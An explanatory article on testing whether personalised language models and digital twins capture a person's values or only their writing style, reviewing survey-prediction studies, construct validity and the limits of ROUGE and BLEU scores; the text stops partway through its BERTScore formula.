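# Testing whether a model has learned a person's values or only their style

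## Style, preferences and values: what the test has to separate

A personalised language model is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adapted to one person using records such as their emails, chat messages, past decisions or answers to a questionnaire. A model meant to answer or choose as that person would is usually called a digital twin. Researchers build such models to forecast how readers, customers or voters will react to something, and some people would like one to handle their correspondence.

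A model that imitates a person may reproduce their phrasing well enough to fool their colleagues and still choose the opposite of what they would on a matter they care about. This failure is easy to miss because a person's wording is visible in every sentence, while their priorities show only when two things they care about conflict, which rarely happens in most people's correspondence.

### Four terms and an example

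Style is how a person expresses things, through word choice, length, tone, punctuation and formality. A preference is a liking for, or choice of, one option over another on a given occasion. A value is a priority that stays fairly stable across situations and wordings and guides the trade-offs a person would make. A goal is something the person is trying to bring about, and it ends once they achieve it or give it up.

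In an invented example, Ana sits on the board of a charity that runs a small hospice. Her style in messages to the other trustees is short and blunt ("No. Fix the roof first."), and she puts patient care above publicity. Her goal this spring is to open the night ward by June. In March she expressed a preference by voting to spend £40,000 on a night nurse rather than a televised gala. Her value is whatever would make her vote for patient care again next year, when the ward is already open and the board must choose between a physiotherapist and a new website.

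Two models have Ana's messages to work from. The chair asks each whether to spend a legacy on a celebrity ambassador or on staff for longer visiting hours. Model A answers, "Ambassador. Obvious. Do it." Any trustee would recognise the wording as Ana's, but she would vote for the staff. Model B answers that, having considered both proposals carefully, it would lean towards the additional staff, since patients would benefit directly. This answer is too formal to sound like Ana, but it follows her priority and matches her vote.

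The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of basic values many AI researchers borrow, describes values as holding across particular actions and situations and as forming an order of importance (Schwartz 2022). In his account, the trade-off among competing values guides behaviour. Ana may have nothing against publicity, but she differs from other people in which value she gives up when it conflicts with another. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) argues that because values conflict, no single response can fully serve all of them, so personalising a model means respecting the person's own trade-offs. A question on which all of Ana's values favour the same answer therefore can't reveal their order.

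Preferences carry less information than values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept, because it records that one option ranks above another and leaves out the reason. The reason carries over to new options. Ana's vote for the nurse fits a priority on patients, a dislike of galas or a grudge against the events company equally well, and these predict different votes next time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person evaluates each option by several distinct standards, weighs those evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. A record of votes contains only the final decision.

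Much of the technical literature overlooks this gap. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample stops at 2024, and some later work on personalisation is more careful. The profile template in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has one field for values and others for verbal quirks, expression style and usual reply length. But the values field is meant for "concrete recurring preferences, irritations, or things I keep siding with", which is closer to a list of preferences than to an order of priorities. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, separate a person's values from their goals, their stance on a given occasion and their manner of communicating. In their example, someone who values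 honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real.

### Three views of what a person's values are

Suppose Ana once voted for a gala. Whether a good model of her should have predicted that vote or should treat it as a lapse depends on what we take her values to be.

On one view they are what her choices reveal. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop all reference to mental states, a history told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Machine learning uses a softened version that allows for error. In the commonest formula, the probability that a person makes choice c is

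P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected worth of that choice to the person and β is how reliably they pick what is worth more to them. If the nurse is worth 2 to Ana and the gala 1, she votes for the nurse 73% of the time when β is 1, and 95% of the time when β is 3. An occasional gala vote is then just noise. The trouble is that different accounts of Ana fit the same votes. Double both worths and halve β, and every probability stays where it was, so her votes alone cannot separate how much she cares from how reliably she acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises this general difficulty along with others. Choices tell us only about situations people really meet, which leaves out most emergencies, and people who have had little may have learned to want little.

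On a second view, what a person endorses on reflection determines her values. According to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, as summarised in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), a desire is a person's own if she also wants it to lead to action and is satisfied with wanting this. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. If Ana voted for the gala because a minister had flattered her, and she regretted it by the weekend, then on this view the vote misrepresents her values. This view makes the answer key harder to obtain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there is no easy way to work out what a person would want after full and calm deliberation.

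The remaining view is that there may be no complete answer to find. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews experiments in which people choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other, and concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer. The way the chair words the question might partly determine how Ana ranks a website against a physiotherapist.

An evaluator does not have to decide which of the three views is correct. A priority counts as Ana's on any of them if it shows in her choices, she stands by it on reflection, and it survives a change in the wording of the question. This roughly matches the definition of a value given above. Where the views differ, the evaluator has to say which one the model is supposed to match.

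### How a model comes to resemble someone

The simplest method is prompting, in which the maker adds a description of the person to the model's input without changing the model itself. The prompt in *Who are you?* (2026) supplies personality scores, a profile of the person's writing habits, an autobiography and past messages. The scores and writing profile are detailed, with entries such as "moderate extraversion (75 / 120)" and a typical sentence length of five to seven words. But none of the four is a statement of which things the person would give up for others, so the model would have to infer this from the autobiography and messages.

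Retrieval handles archives too long to fit in a prompt. For each question, a search program finds passages in the person's records that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. For a question about a celebrity ambassador, it might pull up Ana's emails about celebrities. Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, an essay proposing models that emulate a single user's values, objects that retrieval struggles with material that nobody would know to search for. This is a particular problem for values, because the message that reveals most about how Ana would judge the ambassador may be the one about the roof, which a search for celebrities would probably miss.

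In fine-tuning, the maker trains the model further on the person's data, which adjusts the numerical parameters that determine its output. The data may be the person's own messages, or a record of which of several answers they liked best. In *PRISM-X* (2026), each participant compared four models: an unpersonalised one, one fine-tuned on the pooled preferences of many people, one fine-tuned with weights for that participant's own preferences, and one personalised by prompt. The pooled model is a useful control because if participants like it as much as the one fine-tuned for them, the gain over the unpersonalised model came from answers that please people generally.

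All these methods start from a model trained to predict how a text continues, and fine-tuning on someone's messages usually uses the same task. At each word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty.

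Suppose Ana's archive holds 200 messages of ten words each, and 20 of them settle a conflict between care and publicity, each with a single decisive word. Then only 20 of the 2,000 penalties bear directly on her priority. Most of the others fall as the model learns her brevity and lack of greetings. Even the 20 decisive words may be predictable from habit. If most of the proposals that reached her were for publicity, she mostly wrote "No". A model that has learned only that Ana's messages begin with "No" will do well on nearly all of them, but will wrongly predict "No" when somebody proposes a nurse. This is a confound, meaning that two features occur together in the data and either could explain her choices. The training objective rewards learning the priority wherever it predicts her words better than habit does, but gives no extra credit for learning it.

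### An early demonstration

In 2023 a popular and cheap way to build a chatbot was to fine-tune a smaller, freely available model on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined what the smaller models gained. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of imitation data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better.

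The imitation of style was nearly complete. The last column below shows how closely two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt agree, which is roughly the best any imitator could do.

| Measure | Before imitation training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
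| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

However, the broad imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The raters had mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones, and GPT-4 made the same error when Gudibande and colleagues used it as a judge.

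The finding about the raters carries over well to a person's values because it doesn't depend on the subject matter. The finding about learning is less certain to carry over, for two reasons. First, when Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 questions of the Natural Questions type, its score rose to 27, so imitation can teach substance when the training data concentrate on it. Second, ChatGPT's knowledge was far too large for a small model to absorb from a modest sample, whereas Ana's priority can be stated in one sentence. An archive full of hard board decisions might well teach it.

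A study by Wu and colleagues is a closer parallel. They collected comments, reviews, emails and chats from about 26,000 real users and compared several ways of training a model to respond as a given user would. Models fine-tuned to reproduce users' own replies did worst. They matched the tone well, but their replies were too long and often expressed the opposite opinion from the real person's. In one example, the model reproduced a user's fondness for emojis but missed the user's point. Wu and colleagues got better results by rewarding a model for matching the stance, values, goals and other states that a second language model inferred from the real reply. The resulting model's average score was 16.3% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's, but it was still only about 13%, compared with roughly 10% for the small model they started from. The scoring was also done by a language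 model.

### Other explanations of a good score

Say an evaluator puts twenty of Ana's real board decisions to Model B, and it matches her vote on sixteen. The model may have learned her priority, but four other explanations would also account for the sixteen matches.

1. Copied style. The head of nursing writes her proposals in short, blunt sentences and the publicity firm writes in glossy ones. A model that picks whichever option sounds more like Ana will pick the nursing proposal. If people are rating free-form answers, Ana's voice may win their approval directly, as ChatGPT's did with the crowd workers.
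2. Generally good answers. Most sensible trustees of a hospice would choose a nurse over a gala, and a chatbot with no information about Ana might match fourteen of her votes.
3. Group stereotype. The model may be going on the fact that Ana is a retired ward sister of 61. The score that a model reaches with group facts alone is the stereotype baseline, and only what lies above it can be credit for knowing Ana.
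4. Recall of stated opinions. Ana once wrote "Never pay for a celebrity", and the test asks about a celebrity. Finding the old email is useful, but it gives no assurance about the physiotherapist and the website, on which she has never written a word.

The second explanation is hard to rule out for Model B. We know that it tracks Ana's priority only because we set up the example that way. To an outsider, its courteous prose and concern for patients look just like the output of a chatbot that has never processed any of her writing. Only a case where Ana disagrees with other sensible trustees would distinguish Model B from that chatbot. For instance, she might turn down free television coverage because filming would take two nurses off the ward for an afternoon.

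### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They cannot measure a trait such as conscientiousness directly, as they can height. They can only score behaviour that is supposed to indicate the trait, and the score may reflect something else. An unobservable trait of this kind is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. An English vocabulary test given to recent immigrants as a measure of intelligence has poor construct validity, however carefully the examiners mark it.

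*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several ways to check a language-model test for this. A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the construct. An evaluator might learn a lot about Ana as a trustee from twenty board votes, but little about what she would give up for her family. Scores on different tests of the same construct should also correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less well with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that convergence is useful because every test has errors of its own, such as a confusingly worded question, and what several tests share is more likely to come from the construct. Suppose an evaluator scores thirty personalised models on board votes, on choices about how people spend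 their own money, and on resemblance of wording. If the two sets of choice scores correlate with each other but not with the wording scores, the choice tests are probably measuring something other than style. If all three correlate equally well, the evaluator cannot tell whether the choice tests are measuring anything besides style.

A rating can also combine two constructs by design. In *AI and My Values* (2026), twenty participants judged whether a model's answers sounded like them. The rating covered both the position taken and the manner of expression, because people in the pilot had judged the two together anyway. One participant commented, "that's what I believe, but I wouldn't say it that way". This is Model B's situation, and a middling score for Model B would look the same as a middling score for Model A.

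### When the model acts

For some purposes, style is most of what a person wants. One participant in *AI and My Values* half-joked about disappearing into the forest while the model posted on social media. If the posts are birthday greetings, it matters little that the model doesn't understand the person's priorities.

The difference between learning a person's values and learning surface features matters once the model makes decisions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tests which of the two models generalise from, gives the example of a healthcare assistant with a record of someone repeatedly choosing doctors who take time to explain treatment options. These doctors all happened to practise family medicine, so an assistant that had learned the value and one that had learned the coincidence would be indistinguishable on the past record. The first would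 recommend any doctor who explains things well, but the second would keep recommending family doctors and might steer the person away from a specialist who suited them better.

If Model A answers Ana's board email while she is away, the other trustees will act on "Ambassador. Do it." without checking, even if it is wrong, because it sounds so much like her. If Model B made an error, its stiff prose would at least prompt someone to call and check. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in a passage Gwern quotes, that when we hand our purposes to a machine too fast to interrupt, we had better be sure the purpose inside it is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

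## Predicting choices the person has really made

Before a model acts for Ana, an evaluator can test it on decisions she has already made. The evaluator gives the model some of her past choices and answers and has it predict the rest. A model that has learned only how Ana writes should do little better than one with no information about her.

### Setting up the test

Votes, purchases, donations and survey answers can all serve as held-out choices, which the evaluator keeps from the model and uses only for testing. If the evaluator picks them at random, Ana's vote for the night nurse might end up in the test while her email about the nurse's rota stays in the model's records. The model could then work out the vote without having learned her priorities. The evaluator can instead split the records by date, for example by giving the model everything up to last December and asking it to predict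 later choices. Splitting by topic removes near-duplicates. To test the model on fundraising, the evaluator takes everything about fundraising out of the model's records.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used both splits with a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. They gave their twins answers from before 2023 and had them predict later answers to a different set of questionnaires. But neither split removes a confound that runs through Ana's whole history, such as her proposals for patient care being bluntly worded.

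A few weeks later the evaluator asks Ana a sample of the questions again. The rate at which she repeats her own answers is the retest ceiling. People often contradict themselves, and a model shouldn't be expected to match Ana's answers much more often than she does. Re-asking works better for survey questions than for board votes, which she will probably remember.

The twin's score also needs comparisons. Besides the stereotype baseline, the evaluator can use an average-respondent baseline, which predicts Ana's answers from other people's typical answers and uses no information about her. The evaluator can also load the same software with another trustee's records and have it answer Ana's questions. If that twin does as well as Ana's own, her records contributed nothing to the score.

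Multiple-choice questions take style out of the output, because a twin that only picks an option gets no credit for sounding like Ana. Style can still affect the result through the input. The model might infer her age or occupation from her clipped messages, then use those to predict her likely opinions.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana answers 200 yes-or-no questions about how a charity should spend its money. Her twin matches 140 of her answers, or 70%. When the evaluator asks her the same questions a month later, she gives the same answer to 84% of them. The majority answer among other trustees matches hers on 132 questions, or 66%.

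Researchers often report normalised accuracy, which is the model's score divided by the retest ceiling. Here it is 70/84 = 0.83, which sounds as though the twin has captured five-sixths of Ana. But the average respondent already reaches 66/84 = 0.79 without any information about her. It is more useful to ask how much of the room between the baseline and the ceiling the twin has gained:

(70 − 66) / (84 − 66) = 4/18 = 22%

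The twin's advantage is only eight questions. Suppose it departed from the majority answer 40 times and was right on 24 of those. Tossing a coin 40 times would give 24 or more heads about 13% of the time, so this advantage could be luck. Ana departed from the majority on 68 questions, so the twin correctly predicted 24 of her 68 unusual answers, and it also predicted 16 unusual answers that she didn't give. These counts are better evidence of whether the model has learned her priorities than the 70% figure.

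The ceiling of 84% is approximate. When Ana answers twice, she can slip on either occasion, whereas a model that always gave her usual answer would be wrong only when she slipped the first time. If she gives her usual answer with probability p each time, her two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.84 when p is about 0.91, so a perfect model would match about 91% of her answers. The twin therefore has more room to improve than the simple calculation suggests.

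### The thousand interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made normalised accuracy popular. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. To make a twin of each person, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

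The twins matched 69% of the survey answers and the participants matched 81% of their own, which gives an average normalised accuracy of 0.85. Twins that received only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. The interviews therefore added 0.14, so calling the twins "85% as accurate" as the participants themselves greatly overstates what the interviews contributed.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the way participants talked had helped the model. They had a language model rewrite each transcript as bullet points, which kept the facts and removed the person's manner of speaking. Normalised accuracy fell only to 0.83, so the twins' success depended mostly on what people had said. An evaluator can do the same with Ana's messages.

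### The Funhouse Mirrors studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. To create each person's digital twin, they put that person's earlier answers in a prompt for the language model GPT-4.1, then had it answer the same new questions.

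The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also computed the correlation across people between the humans' answers and their twins' answers. This correlation is high when people who gave higher answers than others have twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

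| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, which was not statistically significant. They also raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were closer to stereotypes than to the people they modeled. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the person's answer and by 0.132 from the answer of a twin given only demographic facts.

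Peng and colleagues describe several other distortions. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and they were more rational and better informed than the people they imitated. They also showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a famous published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned the published result in training, which is a good reason to write new questions for this kind of test.

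Changing the model or its settings helped little. The best version, GPT-4.1 with most of the randomness removed from its output, reached a correlation of 0.232. Peng and colleagues also trained an ordinary statistical model on the same records plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Part of the problem may be that five hundred answers to standard questionnaires contain little information about whether someone will share a particular article.

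### Why accuracy flatters the model

Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why their two measures disagree. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics answers 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 for the first person and 5 for the second. Both methods are off by one point each time, so they are equally accurate, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

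Most answers to most questions are fairly near the average, so predicting the average for everybody produces small errors and a high accuracy score. But that prediction can't produce a correlation across people, because it is the same for everyone. A high correlation across questions for one person is much easier to get, since some questions get higher answers from everyone. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team computed their correlations across questions, which is one reason they were so much higher.

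*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested twins against the average respondent, which few researchers had done before, on four public datasets, including the Funhouse one. The average respondent beat the language model on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Twin-2K-500's creators had reported that its twins reached about 88% of the participants' own retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89.0% and the average respondent 92.6%.

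They then subtracted each question's average from the answers and the predictions, to see how well the twins predicted what was left. The twins explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the remaining variation, depending on the dataset, and 4.4% for the Funhouse data. To check that this depended on having the right person's records, Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions among participants 10,000 times, so that each person was paired with somebody else's twin. The figure never rose above 0.04%, so the twins did contain some information about individuals, but not much.

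Correlation across people can be perfect even when every answer is wrong, as happens if every twin always answers one point higher than its original. An evaluator with only one subject also cannot compute it. For Ana alone, the nearest equivalent is to count how many of her unusual answers the twin reproduces and how many unusual answers it gives that she did not.

### Noisy answers and narrow ones

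Noise in people's answers, which no model can predict, accounts for less than half of the variation the twins missed. Ahn and colleagues could estimate the noise because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered 49 of the questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation left after subtracting the averages, 61% was stable from one occasion to the next, and the twins explained about 5%.

The stable part has two components. Some people give higher answers than others on nearly every question, which accounted for 6 of the 61 percentage points. This may partly be a habit of using the top of the scale, a kind of style that can appear even in multiple-choice data. The other 55 points were specific to the person and the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific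 part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part.

A model that had learned someone's values should do well on the question-specific part, because values determine which questions a person will answer differently from everyone else. The twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific variation on ten questions about support for public policies, compared with almost none on 29 other questions. This is encouraging, because policy views are closer to values than most survey topics are. However, the twins' records included demographic information, and party loyalty might explain much of this success.

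Twins' answers also tend to vary too little from person to person. In the Funhouse studies, the twins' answers were less spread out than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When a model has little information about a person, a typical answer is the safest guess, and guessing safely raises its accuracy score. But typical answers fit people with unusual views poorly, and Jia and colleagues found that their twins were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers.

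Making the answers more varied doesn't solve the problem. After further training on the participants' earlier answers, the spread of the Funhouse twins' answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But Ahn and colleagues found that these twins recovered less than half as much of the question-specific variation as before. Too often, a twin gave an unusual answer that the person it was modeling had not given.

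### Better results in 2026

Some newer twins have done considerably better. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. With all the available information, their best versions reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation across people of 0.59, three times the Funhouse correlation.

In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues reran the twins with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Peng's team had pointed out that outsiders could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test, so Park's team checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview. Choosing the most common answer to each remaining question was right 59.3% of the time, and twins with only demographic facts reached 60.4%. Twins with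 both the interview and the person's other survey answers reached 72.8%, against a retest ceiling of 79.5%. By the calculation used for Ana's twin, these twins achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

How close the test questions were to the records probably explains more of the difference from the Funhouse results than the models do. The twins in the revised study had the person's answers to other questions in the same survey, and the interview contained the explicit answer to about one scored question in ten. The German twins were also tested on questions from the survey that supplied their records, where an answer about someone's job may reveal several others. The twins in the Funhouse studies instead faced new questions written by researchers with many different interests. Jia and colleagues, who took the records and the test questions from different questionnaires given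 on different dates, found only small gains even with recent models. A model with no personal information matched 48% of answers exactly, and the best twins matched 54%.

A value should carry over to new situations, so questions far from the examples the model learned from give better evidence. If Ana's twin has learned that she puts patients first, it should be able to apply that to a question about car parking.

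### Do the answers fit together as a person's do?

A personality questionnaire contains several questions on each trait, and people's answers to them are correlated. Someone who reports being talkative will usually also report being outgoing. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether digital twins' answers on the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits, are correlated in the same way.

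On the first of the two questionnaires, the model Gemma-4-31B reproduced the grouping of questions into five traits however much information it had about each person. The other three models sometimes put questions in the wrong group. None of the models met a stricter requirement, called metric invariance, that each question be as strongly related to its trait in the twins as in people. The strength of this relationship differed significantly for more than half of the questions, and it was often greater in the twins. The same openness score may therefore not mean quite the same thing for a twin as for a person.

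Twins are also too consistent when they answer attitude surveys. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.12 for the participants, 0.36 for twins given only demographic facts, and 0.21 for twins given the most information. The twins' attitudes also followed political ideology too closely. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several other studies in which simulated respondents were too consistent.

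Making a person's opinions fit together too neatly is a serious fault in a model of their values. Ana might be a religious conservative who supports assisted dying because of what she has seen on the wards. The other trustees would learn a good deal from that exception about what she puts first, but a twin with this fault would probably leave it out.

### Answers that cost nothing

Nearly all of these results concern what people said in surveys. A person's values show in what she would give up, and Ana gives up nothing by ticking a box in favour of a night nurse. The economic games in the study by Park and colleagues come closer to testing values, because participants divided and risked real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another.

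Twins with richer records did no better on the games than twins with only demographic facts. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, the demographic twins had an error of 0.27 in the revised study, and twins with both interviews and surveys had 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room for improvement. The richer twins' predictions also correlated less with people's choices, at 0.45 to 0.50, than the demographic twins' predictions did, at 0.56.

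The same records that raised the survey score by twelve points did not improve predictions of choices about money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect what they do when something is at stake. This is the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes to learn a person's priorities by asking. However, it rests on only five games, with modest sums and no history between the players. Someone's generosity to a stranger online may be a poor guide to how they would vote on a hospice board.

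An evaluator should therefore give more weight to held-out choices that required some sacrifice, such as donations, or votes that annoyed a friend. But a real choice depends on the options available and who was watching, and most people make few that bear on any one value. Ana might have made only twenty choices that required a sacrifice in five years on the board, which is too few to tell whether a twin that predicts them well is good or just lucky.

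### Useful for averages

Many people who build twins don't need to predict what an individual like Ana will choose. A market researcher wants to know how a thousand customers will react on average, and errors about individuals may cancel out. The study by Jia and colleagues gives this view some support, because personal information improved the overall distribution of answers much more than it improved individual predictions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 and provides an even clearer example. In one experiment, describing the same options as gains or as losses shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. Yet among people who had received the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The twins' answers showed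 roughly the right average effect but gave essentially no information about who would answer higher or lower than others.

But averages from twins are also often wrong. In the Funhouse studies, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate makes it about as reliable as a survey of ten people. In four of the 12 experiments Wang and colleagues examined, the twins' effect went in the opposite direction from the human one, although in two of these it was close to zero. A researcher who hasn't run the human study can't tell which effects the twins got right.

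The usual remedy is to survey some real people and use their answers to correct the twins. This removes the bias, but it reduces the number of people needed only if the twins can predict individuals. If the correlation between twins and people in the same experimental condition is ρ, the correction can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most about ρ². The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, which gives a reduction of 6.7%, equivalent to recruiting 7% more participants. The median was 0.028, for a reduction of less than 0.1%. Wang and colleagues found that the twins could not make up for the missing participants even when a study was only 10% short of its intended sample.

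Good averages don't help someone who wants a model of Ana in particular. If the evaluator shuffled the twins' answers among all the trustees, for example by swapping the votes of Ana's twin and the treasurer's twin, every average would stay the same.

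## Scoring wording and writing style

Multiple-choice tests keep style out of the model's output, but many personalised models write whole replies. Researchers often score such a model with software that takes seconds to measure how similar its reply is to the one Ana actually sent. These scores mostly measure style and, to a lesser extent, topic, so a model can score well even when it decides the opposite of what Ana would.

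### Counting shared words

The oldest scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Fund the clinic" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of such scores for grading automatic summaries against summaries that people had written. The human text is the reference and the machine's text is the candidate. ROUGE-N starts from recall:

recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

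Precision divides the same number of matches by the n-grams in the candidate. Evaluators now usually report a combination of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, recall is L divided by the length of the reference, and precision is L divided by the length of the candidate.

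BLEU comes from machine translation and is built on precision:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the precisions for runs of one to four words. A word that the candidate repeats earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's.

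### A reversed decision with a high score

Suppose the chair asks Ana whether to split a bequest between a clinic and a gala. She writes back, "No. Fund the clinic, not the gala." The table shows scores for three replies a model might have written in her place.

| Model's reply | Ana's priority | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No. Fund the gala, not the clinic." | Reversed | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
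| "No gala. Fund the clinic." | Kept | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "I'd rather we paid for the health centre than a party" | Kept | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The reversed reply uses exactly Ana's seven words, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. It also has five of her six word pairs, all but "clinic, not". The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both replies is "no fund the … not the", which is five words out of seven. The reply about the health centre shares only the word "the" with Ana's, so its precision is 1/11, its recall 1/7 and its F1 0.11.

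All four scores rank "No gala. Fund the clinic." below the reversal, even though it is as blunt as Ana and reaches her decision. So the low score of the health centre reply can't be excused just because that reply doesn't sound like her.

The BLEU figures count each punctuation mark as a word. If the evaluator strips the punctuation first, the reversed reply shares no four-word run with Ana's, and its BLEU score drops from 0.45 to zero. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, warned that BLEU is a family of scores with different settings. Switching between common ways of preparing the text changed one translation system's score by as much as 1.8 points out of 100. The effect on a single short message is far larger because BLEU was meant for whole collections of sentences.

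Lin was aware of the problem with reversals. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, ROUGE-2 gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.50, but it penalises changes in word order whether or not they change the meaning. "The gunman police killed" also gets 0.50, even though the police still do the killing.

These scores became popular because they work well for the jobs they were designed for. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) compared BLEU with human ratings of five translations of the same Chinese texts, three by machines and two by people, and found a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges. A translator, however, gets the content from the original text and mainly has to put it into English well, while a personalised model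 also has to make the decision it expresses.

Another problem is that many different replies would be acceptable. Translation has only a mild form of this problem, yet Post reports that one English–Finnish system's score rose from 22.04 to 25.25 when the evaluators added a second reference translation, although the system's output had not changed. Ana could have declined the gala in dozens of ways, but only the reply she sent counts as correct. She would probably word it differently a second time. To find out how differently, the evaluator can have her answer some old messages again without looking at her first replies.

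### Comparing meaning instead of words

Embedding scores deal with paraphrases better. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model computes for a word or a text, such that items with similar meanings or uses get similar vectors. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compute a vector for each word in its context, so the same word gets somewhat different vectors in different sentences. They then pair each word of the reference with the most similar word of the candidate and average the similarities:

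recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

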